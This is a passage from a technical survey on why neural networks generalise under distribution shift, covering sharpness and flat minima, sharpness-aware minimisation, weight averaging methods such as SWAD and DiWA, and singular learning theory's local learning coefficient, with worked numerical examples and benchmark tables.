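Other methods train models to disagree on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the accuracy of such methods could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled images were unsuitable. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of these images and reports benefits on ImageNet.

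Even with a perfectly diverse collection of models, a practitioner still has to choose which one to use. In-distribution accuracy is not enough to make this choice, so Teney and colleagues require outside information, such as a small labelled sample of shifted data or an expert who checks which parts of the image each model uses.

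## Flat minima and weight averaging

Of the properties that can be measured on the training data, flatness is the best-known candidate for predicting which models will cope well with a distribution shift. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it. If new data change the loss landscape slightly, a network at a flat minimum should still have a low loss, while one at a sharp minimum may not.

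### Measuring sharpness

Write L(w) for the training loss at the parameter setting w. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, with one row and one column for each parameter. The slope at a minimum is zero, so a small change δ in the parameters raises the loss by

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

The largest eigenvalue of H is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, or the total curvature. If δ is random noise with standard deviation ρ in every parameter, the loss rises on average by about ½ρ² times the trace.

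Another common measure is the worst-case loss in a small ball around the minimum:

sharpness(w) = max of L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ of length at most ρ.

For small ρ, this is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. For larger ρ, it also depends on parts of the landscape that the second derivatives at a single point do not describe.

### The description-length argument

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argue that such minima correspond to simple networks, which should overfit less. Their argument uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one with the shortest combined description of the model and its errors. Hinton and van Camp (1993) had already applied this principle to networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing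 the Description Length of the Weights*, and Marty and colleagues later used it to measure the complexity of shortcuts.

A network in a flat minimum takes few bits to describe because one can round its weights. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss hardly changes when the weight moves by 0.05 either way. We then only need to specify which of 20 intervals contains the weight, which takes about 4.3 bits. If the weight can move by only 0.0005, there are 2,000 intervals, and specifying one takes about 11 bits. For a million such weights, the difference is more than six million bits.

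Like the classical theorem, this argument concerns overfitting. It gives a reason to expect similar performance on new examples from the same source, but not on examples from a different one.

### One function, flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. Take a network with one input, a weight w, a ReLU unit and an output weight a. If w is positive, the network multiplies every positive input by aw. With a single training example, whose input and answer are both 1, the loss is

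L = (aw − 1)² / 2.

Every setting with aw = 1 is a minimum. The second derivative there is a² with respect to w and w² with respect to a, so the trace of the Hessian is a² + w². At a = w = 1 the trace is 2. At w = 10 and a = 0.1 it is 100.01, although the network computes the same function. Adding 0.1 to a raises the loss to 0.005 at the first minimum and to 0.5 at the second.

The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, where multiplying a layer's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by that number leaves every output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that this can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The 1997 definition, by contrast, counts all minima in the example as equally flat, because the region of low loss follows the curve aw = 1 without end and has infinite area.

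They suspect the conflict arises because flatness depends on how one writes the parameters, while the Bayesian quantity behind the description-length argument does not. In the example, moving from w = 1 to w = 10 means a must be specified ten times more precisely, but w ten times less precisely.

The rescaling objection proves that sharp versions of good networks exist, but not that training finds them. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021), Zhang, Reid and colleagues rescaled the parameters of networks and then continued training, and flatness quickly returned to a more typical value. But they also found that the correlation between flatness and test accuracy could break down when they replaced plain SGD with Adam or Entropy-SGD, an SGD variant designed to find wide valleys.

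### Measures that ignore scale

One answer to the objection is adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change in proportion to its size. If both weights in the example grow by 10 per cent, their product becomes 1.21 and the loss rises to 0.022, whether they start at a = w = 1 or at w = 10 and a = 0.1.

Other changes to a network can still alter its measured sharpness without changing the predicted labels. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness. They therefore also measured sharpness after normalising the outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that rescaling individual units can still change measures that correct for the scale of whole layers.

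Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a similar fault in an easily computed stand-in for relative flatness, a measure based on the network's last layer. That layer gives each class a score, and only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes no prediction but can make the stand-in arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the stand-in on average, compared with centring the weights on zero.

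The fault matters because other researchers had used the stand-in to certify how far an input can move before the loss rises by a given amount. Opazo also found that the certificate wrongly omits the slope of the loss for individual examples. At a minimum of the loss, these slopes average zero, but most are not zero individually. In a counterexample with three training examples, the loss rose by more than 210 times the amount the certificate allowed. In tests on the internal features of trained CIFAR-10 networks, a safe distance calculated from curvature alone allowed the loss to rise too much in 24 per cent of cases. The repaired certificate includes the slope and uses only the differences between the classes' weights.

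Even a sharpness measure free of such faults may not be lower for the function that generalises better. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a network that multiplies each input feature by a coefficient βᵢ, itself the product of two weights. With a suitable correction for scale, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Suppose one network has coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Average-case sharpness is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the network that uses one feature counts as flatter. Worst-case sharpness is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the network that uses all four features counts as flatter. Which network generalises better depends on whether few or many features matter in the data.

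### The prior as a replacement

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing flatness with P(f), the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f. P(f) is the volume of all parameter settings that compute f, weighted by the prior. Rescaling moves a network from one of these settings to another, so it leaves P(f) unchanged. The volume is also finite, because the prior gives very little weight to very large parameters.

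They support the proposal with a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m training examples has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

In their experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, log P(f) predicted test error much more reliably than flatness, including after rescaling and with different optimisers. On this account, flatness is an imperfect local sign of a large volume, since a large region can contain sharp places. They identified each function by its labels on the training images and on test images from the same source, so the result doesn't show that P(f) predicts errors on shifted images.

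### Training for flatness

Sharpness measured on the training data, including adaptive sharpness, also misses one way a network can fail under shift. A dead pixel is black in every training image, so the curvature along its weight is zero whether the weight is 0 or 10. A network that ignores the pixel and one that responds strongly to it can therefore be equally flat, although only the second will make errors when the pixel lights up.

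Researchers have nevertheless tried to improve accuracy on shifted data by looking for flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the ordinary training objective with

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ).

At each step, SAM calculates the gradient and moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters. In the two-weight example, with ρ = 0.1, the worst nearby loss is about 0.01 at a = w = 1 and about 0.5 at w = 10. SAM would therefore favour the first setting, although both settings give the same function.

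It is unclear whether SAM works because it finds flat minima. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to generalise. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so something besides flatness must explain their success.

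Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) is a method for finding flat regions of the loss by averaging a network's parameters. Late in training, the parameters tend to move around the edge of a basin, and their average lies closer to its centre. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average the parameters from every training step over a period that starts when the loss on held-out data from the training domains stops falling. The period ends when that loss has risen clearly above its earlier level. The result is a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one trained without averaging. On four collections of pictures in different styles, SWAD found flatter minima than ordinary training or SAM.

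The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, that Cha and colleagues reported on DomainBed. All the networks have 50 layers and were pretrained on ImageNet. The results date from 2021, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not as a guide to what current models can do.

| Test collection | Ordinary training | SAM | SWAD | SWAD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
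| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 77.5 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs) | 46.1 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| DomainNet (345 categories in six styles) | 40.9 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 |

Part of SWAD's lead over ordinary training comes from longer training. Cha and colleagues trained on DomainNet for three times as many steps as earlier work. When they reran ordinary training under their own conditions, its average rose to 64.2, which reduces SWAD's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7.

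The remaining gain doesn't seem to come from better in-distribution accuracy. In a separate comparison on PACS, CutMix, which trains on images that each combine parts of two others, raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6 to 97.6 per cent but lowered accuracy on the unseen style from 85.3 to 83.8 per cent. SWAD almost matched CutMix's in-distribution accuracy, with 97.7 per cent, but scored 87.1 per cent on the unseen style.

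### The bound behind SWAD

Cha and colleagues justify the search for flat minima with a bound on the error in a new domain. In words, it is

target error < robust training loss + ½ × average divergence + confidence term.

The robust training loss is the highest training loss within a distance γ of the chosen parameters, so it is low only in a flat region. The divergence between a training domain and the target is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in the two domains. The confidence term depends on the number of training examples, the size of the parameter space and γ.

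Flatness affects only the robust loss. The divergence depends on the data alone, so no choice of parameters can reduce it. In the red-pixel example, a yellow pixel has probability 0 in training and 1 in use. Half the divergence is therefore 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent however flat the minimum is. For any smaller shift, a given improvement in flatness lowers the bound by as much as it would with no shift.

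The confidence term is also far too large to be informative. It contains the logarithm of the number of balls of size γ needed to cover the parameter space, and this logarithm grows with the number of parameters. With 23 million parameters, 10,000 training images, and a parameter space only ten times as wide as γ, the term is above 70, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore motivates SWAD but cannot explain its results.

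Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that flatness cannot explain the pattern in the table either. SAM minimises sharpness directly, yet it scores lower than SWAD, and adding SAM to SWAD lowers the average by 1.4 points. On OfficeHome, they found that averaging and SAM gave similarly flat minima and using both gave flatter ones, but averaging alone was the most accurate on the unseen style.

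### Averaging weights as an ensemble

Ramé and colleagues explain the success of weight averaging by its resemblance to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. If the networks have similar weights, each one's output is approximately the output of the network with the average weights, plus a term proportional to the difference between its weights and the average. Averaging the outputs cancels these terms because the differences add up to zero, so the network with averaged weights gives nearly the same output as the ensemble. The error grows with the square of the distance between the weights.

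This lets them split the expected error on shifted data, for squared-error loss, into four parts:

expected error = E[bias² + var/M + ((M − 1)/M) × cov] + O(Δ²).

The expectation E runs over inputs x and answers y in the new data. Let f̄(x) be the average prediction over all the networks that the training procedure might produce. Then

- bias is y − f̄(x), the error that remains after averaging over every possible run;
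- var is the variance of a single network's prediction around f̄(x);
- cov is the covariance between the predictions of two networks, which is high when they tend to err in the same direction;
- Δ, the locality term, is the largest distance between any network's weights and the average weights.

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by M. Covariance between the networks limits the benefit, since averaging 20 identical networks achieves nothing. The benefit also depends heavily on the kind of shift, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.20 under a diversity shift, while bias² is 0.50 and the variance is 0.02 under a correlation shift. The covariance is three quarters of the variance for similar networks and a quarter for diverse ones. If the locality term is negligible, the expected errors are as follows.

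| | One network | Average of 20 similar networks | Average of 20 diverse networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity shift | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Correlation shift | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Weight averaging does not remove an error that every run shares. If every run learns to rely on the blue sticker on a mango, their average will rely on it too, and will be wrong when the sticker's relation to the answer changes. Ramé and colleagues prove that when the in-distribution bias is small, the bias on new data comes from a changed relation between input and answer, or from inputs outside the range of the training data. Weight averaging accordingly failed on Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses at test time.

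The variance, by contrast, grows as new inputs get further from the training inputs, because the training data constrain the predictions less. The proof covers very wide networks that behave like Gaussian processes, and it assumes that training examples hardly influence one another. The prediction still fits the benchmark. Diversity shift dominates the DomainBed collections in the table, so they are a favourable test for averaging. The gains there are no reason to expect averaging to help on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue that every run can learn.

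The account also suggests averaging more diverse weights than SWAD does, since SWAD's come from a single run and are similar. Diverse weight averaging (DiWA) fine-tunes the same pretrained network many times, with different learning rates, data augmentation and other settings. It then averages the set of weights from each run that was most accurate on held-out data from the training domains. In the best configuration on DomainBed, average accuracy was 65.6 per cent for ordinary training, 67.2 for an ensemble of 20 networks, 67.6 for averaging the weights of 20 networks, and 68.0 for averaging those of 60. The averaged network did at least as well as the ensemble, but needs the computation of only one network for each prediction.

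Diversity can also explain why SAM and averaging combine badly. Cha and colleagues had conjectured that SAM restricts how much the parameters vary during training. Ramé and colleagues then found that checkpoints from the same run made more similar errors under SAM than under ordinary training. This is better evidence for the ensemble account than the higher benchmark score, because the flatness bound predicts that SAM and averaging should combine well.

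### When averaged weights still work

Averaging the weights of separate networks can work, which is surprising because two networks can compute the same function while their average computes a different one. For example, a network with two inputs and two ReLU units can compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) by using its first unit for x₁ and its second for x₂. Another network computes the same function with the units swapped. In the average of the two, each unit has an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

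Averaging works when the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between the networks' weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Earlier experiments found this property among networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Plausibly, the shared starting point already determines each unit's role, so units seldom swap roles during fine-tuning.

Ramé and colleagues found that even when networks shared a start, their average could do worse than the individual networks if the training settings were extreme or the final classification layers began with different weights. DiWA therefore needs networks that differ enough to make different errors but stay close enough for their average to work.

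An ensemble of predictions has no such limit, and networks in separate basins may differ more usefully. Wilson and Izmailov's one-dimensional problem is evidence that separate basins can contain functions that extrapolate differently from the same data. It does not show that each basin corresponds to a recognisable strategy, such as judging a sentence by its word overlap rather than its grammar.

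Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can adopt different strategies. On one part of the HANS test, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent across McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT. Measuring the loss along straight lines between these copies' weights would show whether the copies that rely on word overlap share a basin. If loss barriers separate them from the others, averaging weights would be safe only among copies with the same strategy, and it could not correct the error they share.

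### Does flatness predict accuracy under shift?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatter networks generalise better by comparing adaptive sharpness with test error. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If flatness helps, sharpness and error should be clearly positively correlated, or at least the flattest models should have low error.

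Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative on both ordinary and shifted images. For 50 of the BERT copies, the correlation never exceeded 0.04 on the standard test or on HANS, so sharpness could not identify the copies that relied on shallow cues.

Among 72 versions of CLIP, the original and 71 fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones consistently made more errors on renditions, sketches and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. This is probably because higher learning rates, which tend to lead to flatter minima, also move the network further from the original CLIP, which learned its features from a much larger and more varied dataset.

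In some narrower comparisons, flatter networks did tend to be more accurate on in-distribution data, for example among small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same data augmentation. This relation no longer held when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different augmentation, and the trend on corrupted images was even less clear. This may be why earlier work on small datasets found stronger support for flatness.

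### Data augmentation makes minima flatter, or sharper

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, defend flatness by linking changes in the input to changes in the parameters. A unit that multiplies an input x by a weight w gives the same result whether x or w rises by 10 per cent. So if augmentation keeps the loss low for all small changes to the training images, the loss should also stay low for some range of changes to the parameters.

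They prove that the sharpest solution that fits such augmented data is no sharper than the sharpest one that fits the original images. This does not determine which solution training finds on either dataset. Their bound on the error in a new domain has the same weakness as SWAD's, because the divergence between the domains is a separate term.

Their experiments support the connection for corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, reduced one measure of sharpness from 1.01 to 0.37 and the error score on corrupted images from 30.5 to 10.6. StyleAug, which repaints images in other styles and produces almost no images close to the originals, raised the sharpness measure to 1.14 and left the error score at 30.5.

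The pattern is different for changes of style. On PACS, Yoo and Yoon report 83.7 per cent for StyleAug, the best result of the methods they compared, against 79.8 for ordinary training and 79.5 for PixMix. On OfficeHome, only one of the five augmentation methods beat ordinary training, by 0.3 points. The simplest explanation for the PACS result is that repainted photographs resemble the paintings and cartoons in the test data. The gain would then come from more varied training data and would not depend on flatness.

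Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about geometry. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from ten starting points and repeated each run with augmentation, SAM or a penalty on large weights. Augmentation with SAM raised accuracy from 72.0 to 90.8 per cent on ordinary test images and from 58.6 to 71.4 per cent on corrupted ones. It also raised relative flatness, a measure that is higher for sharper minima, from 35 to 4,971. The penalty on large weights alone also made the minima somewhat sharper, but did not improve accuracy.

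One proposal is that sharpness reflects the function a network has to learn. In a small experiment, networks had to separate an inner circle of points from an outer one. Moving the circles closer together made the minima sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. A task with a tight boundary between the classes may require a sharp solution.

The hundredfold difference on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. The networks without augmentation fitted almost every training image, while those with augmentation and SAM fitted about 98 per cent. Measures based on cross-entropy shrink as a network becomes more confident on data it has already fitted, so part of the difference may reflect confidence rather than the complexity of the function.

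Both groups found that augmentation can make networks more accurate on corrupted images, but they disagree about whether it makes minima flatter. They used different networks, augmentation methods and measures of sharpness. Yoo and Yoon measured the loss in a neighbourhood of the solution and avoided measures based on curvature at a single point, whereas relative flatness uses that curvature. Applying both kinds of measure to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks rather than the measures.

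## Singular learning theory and the volume around a solution

Curvature measures treat the loss around a solution as a bowl that rises in every direction, but the loss around a trained network rarely has this shape. In the two-weight network with loss (aw − 1)²/2, every point on the curve aw = 1 is a minimum, so the loss stays at zero along the curve and rises only away from it. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. All other models are singular, including neural networks. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, describes a solution by how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters around it shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases.

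### What second derivatives miss

The Laplace approximation replaces a posterior with a Gaussian that is wide in directions of low curvature. In directions of zero curvature, the Gaussian would be infinitely wide, so the approximation fails. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that minima with such zero-curvature directions cause both this failure and the surprisingly good generalisation of networks.

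Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, point out that the usual summaries of the Hessian lose information about directions in which the loss has zero curvature. The trace and the largest eigenvalue ignore these directions. The rank determines how many there are, but it does not distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from one in which it does not rise at all.

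### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, is 1 in simple cases, so that the logarithm drops out. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly.

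For a single parameter w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide, a ratio of ten. The ratio grows as ε gets smaller.

| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 |
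| a² + b² | 2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 2 | 1/2, with a logarithmic factor |
| a²b⁴ | 2 | 1/4 |

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but it can be far lower in a singular model because a direction in parameter space that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing to λ.

When λ is calculated in a small region around one solution, it is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) relate it to the description-length argument for flat minima in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the parameters to the tighter tolerance takes λ more bits. They also prove that a smooth, reversible change of parameters leaves the LLC unchanged, so the rescaling objection to flatness does not apply to it. In the two-weight example, λ is 1/2 at every point on the curve aw = 1, although the curvature at w = 10 is about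 fifty times that at w = 1.

### Free energy and the choice between solutions

The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe's formula for a region around a solution, without its smaller terms, is

F ≈ n × L + λ × log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average training loss and the logarithm is natural. The second term comes from the volume. With n examples, the posterior can tell apart average losses that differ by about 1/n, so the parameters that still fit fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log n.

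Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B but a λ 50 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to A's free energy relative to B's, and the lower λ subtracts 50 × ln 1,000 ≈ 345, so the posterior puts far more probability near A. With 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the lower λ subtracts only about 576, so the posterior puts far more probability near B. The two effects balance at about 54,500 examples.

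Watanabe called this competition within a single model "internal model selection". It resembles the compression account of shortcuts, where a complex rule also becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples. In that account the description length of a rule was a fixed number of bits, but here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with n because more data constrain the parameters more tightly.

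The same coefficient determines how well Bayesian prediction generalises. Under the theory's conditions, the expected error of the Bayesian model average, measured as the extra log loss on new data compared with the true probabilities, is about λ/n for large n. With 100,000 examples, a regular model with a million parameters would have an expected error of 500,000/100,000 = 5 by this formula, which is too large for its predictions to be useful. A singular model of the same size with a λ of 500 would have an expected error of 0.005, so a large number of parameters need not lead to overfitting.

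### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for a few simple kinds of model. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a trained network by varying its parameters and measuring how much the loss rises.

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Repeatedly take a small downhill step on a batch of data, add random noise, and pull the parameters slightly back towards w*. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Its samples approximately follow a posterior that is confined to the neighbourhood of w* and counts each example with a weight of only 1/log n.
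3. Average the training loss over the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/log n.

If n is 100,000 and the average loss is 0.02 higher than at w*, the estimate is 0.02 × 100,000/11.5, or about 174. Multiplying the loss difference by n/ln n makes the estimate match the definition, in which a direction contributes 1/2 if the loss rises as w², 1/4 if it rises as w⁴, and nothing if it stays constant.

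The LLC estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. For an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, the true value is unknown, so only the differences between training runs are informative. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss.

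### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set early but improves on new examples only much later, often suddenly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising basin with a lower LLC. Using 100 random seeds, they trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53. After the networks had fitted the training data, the LLC, estimated from that data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The trace of the Hessian followed a similar course at first, but it began to rise again after the networks had generalised, while the LLC kept falling to a plateau.

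However, their formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. For a network with K hidden units and arithmetic modulo p, they give an LLC of at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising solution. With the experiment's K of 1,024, the memorising solution's LLC is at most 27,136 and the generalising solution's is 80,896, which reverses the proposed order. The two values are not fully comparable, because the memorising value treats the first layer as frozen and the generalising value would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct units. The evidence for the proposed order is therefore the measured curve.

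Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same arithmetic task, 168 grokked. The relationship was in the expected direction but weak, and a second experiment on a different kind of small network was inconclusive. Lakkapragada also mentions a curve-fitting task in which a large memorising network had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalised. This does not contradict the theory, which is about solutions within one model, but it shows that LLCs cannot be ranked across architectures.

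### Stages in language models

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, most of which coincided with recognisable changes in the model. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, and then common longer sequences. It then formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that the same fragment will follow it again.

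They found similar stages in a smaller transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. This model first learned a robust version of the skill and then, in its last two stages, specialised to the training distribution. Here, Hessian-based statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did.

Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. The estimates were still stable when the pull towards the current parameters was strong enough.

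The sampler used to estimate the LLC can fail on much larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, note that researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the sampler on Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the solution. When the pull towards the solution was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples contained almost no information about the loss.

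Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region in which the predictions stay the same. They measured the geometry of 144 components at 154 points in training and compared it with how much the model's ability to match brackets depended on each component. When a component's curvature changed, its effect on the task tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The correlation also uses the trace of a curvature matrix, the kind of measure the LLC was meant to improve on. The result is therefore evidence that loss geometry reflects how a large model works, but not that the LLC adds much information beyond curvature at this scale.

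### From correlation to proof

The λ/n law concerns Bayesian averages, but the LLC describes a single trained network. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) point out in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the link between the LLC and a trained network's generalisation had been only empirical, and they prove two results that begin to explain it.

The rank of the Hessian at a minimum is at most 2λ, so a low LLC guarantees that the loss curves in only a few directions. The converse fails, since a loss of w⁴ has a Hessian of rank zero but a λ of 1/4.

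The second result limits how varied the networks near a best solution can be. Choose a tolerance τ and ask how many loss functions are needed so that the loss function of every nearby network is within τ of one of them. The number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are positive constants and τ must be larger than ρ. Bounds of this kind normally have the number of parameters in the exponent. With 2λ in its place, a huge network can have a small bound, and fewer distinct functions leave less room for the training error to differ from the error on new data.

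Both theorems require an analytic loss, which excludes networks with ReLU units, and the second also assumes that some parameter setting is perfect. Neither shows that training ends near a solution with a low LLC.

*My criticism of singular learning theory* (Skalse, 2023) makes a more basic objection, that a low LLC doesn't by itself mean a function is simple in any ordinary sense. One can build a model of simple polynomials in which an implausible function has a lower LLC than a plausible one. A defender of the theory replied that the LLC measures how much information it takes to refine parameters within a given model, not the intrinsic simplicity of a function. Cullen and colleagues' experiments illustrate this, since wider networks had higher LLCs even though all the networks had learned the same arithmetic.

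The defender also conceded that the theory does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, though it comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than examples can generalise. A full explanation would have to show why such data give networks low coefficients. Skalse expects more from studying the map from parameters to functions, the approach behind the experiments on randomly drawn networks.

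### Does SGD follow the Bayesian preference?

Watanabe's formulas describe a posterior, but SGD does not sample from one. Whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way is a central open question, according to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*. Tests of the volume hypothesis found rough agreement in some settings and large gaps in others, mostly with little data.

Defenders reply that the noise in SGD pushes parameters towards regions of larger volume. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that SGD behaves locally like a flattened version of the posterior, limited to the regions it can reach. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared SGD with the Bayesian posterior in a tiny autoencoder, a network that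 compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When training jumped from one solution to another, the new solution had a lower loss and a higher LLC. The free-energy formula predicts the same kind of switch as the number of examples grows.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, shows how noise could produce the preference. For two parameters a and b with loss a⁴b², the loss is zero wherever a or b is zero. On the line b = 0, λ is 1/2 because the loss rises as b² away from the line, while on the line a = 0 it rises as a⁴ and λ is 1/4. If training has reached the line b = 0 at some non-zero a, noise constantly knocks b away from zero and the slope pushes it back. The loss confines b less tightly when a is small, so the slope also pushes a towards zero. In Larsson's equation, this push has an average strength of 2/|a|, which grows without limit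 as a shrinks. Once a reaches zero, the parameters stay on the line a = 0, which has the lower λ.

Larsson derives a candidate for this motion in the general case, but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The analysis assumes that the loss is analytic and that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of SGD's noise. The parameters also move only within a connected region of zero loss, so they could miss a solution with a lower coefficient outside it.

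Even with a perfect Bayesian sampler, the formulas hold only as n goes to infinity, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for networks with many parameters the errors at realistic n could be enormous. One of Lakkapragada's experiments shows how limited precision affects estimates. For polynomials of degree up to 1,000, the estimated LLCs were below the theoretical value of half the degree. A possible reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss and the sampler can vary them almost freely. This is more likely than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients may give the same function on the narrow range of inputs used, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

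### Equal coefficients, different answers

The volume V(ε) is defined by the loss on the training distribution, so λ depends on that distribution as well as on the solution. We therefore cannot tell from λ, just as we cannot tell from flatness, whether a network responds to a dead pixel. For example, a model might compute w₁x + w₂y when the correct output is x and y is always 0 in training. The solutions (1, 0) and (1, 5) then both have zero training loss and a λ of 1/2, but the second is wrong by 5 when y is 1. If y had varied in training, only (1, 0) would have been a minimum, and its λ would have been 1.

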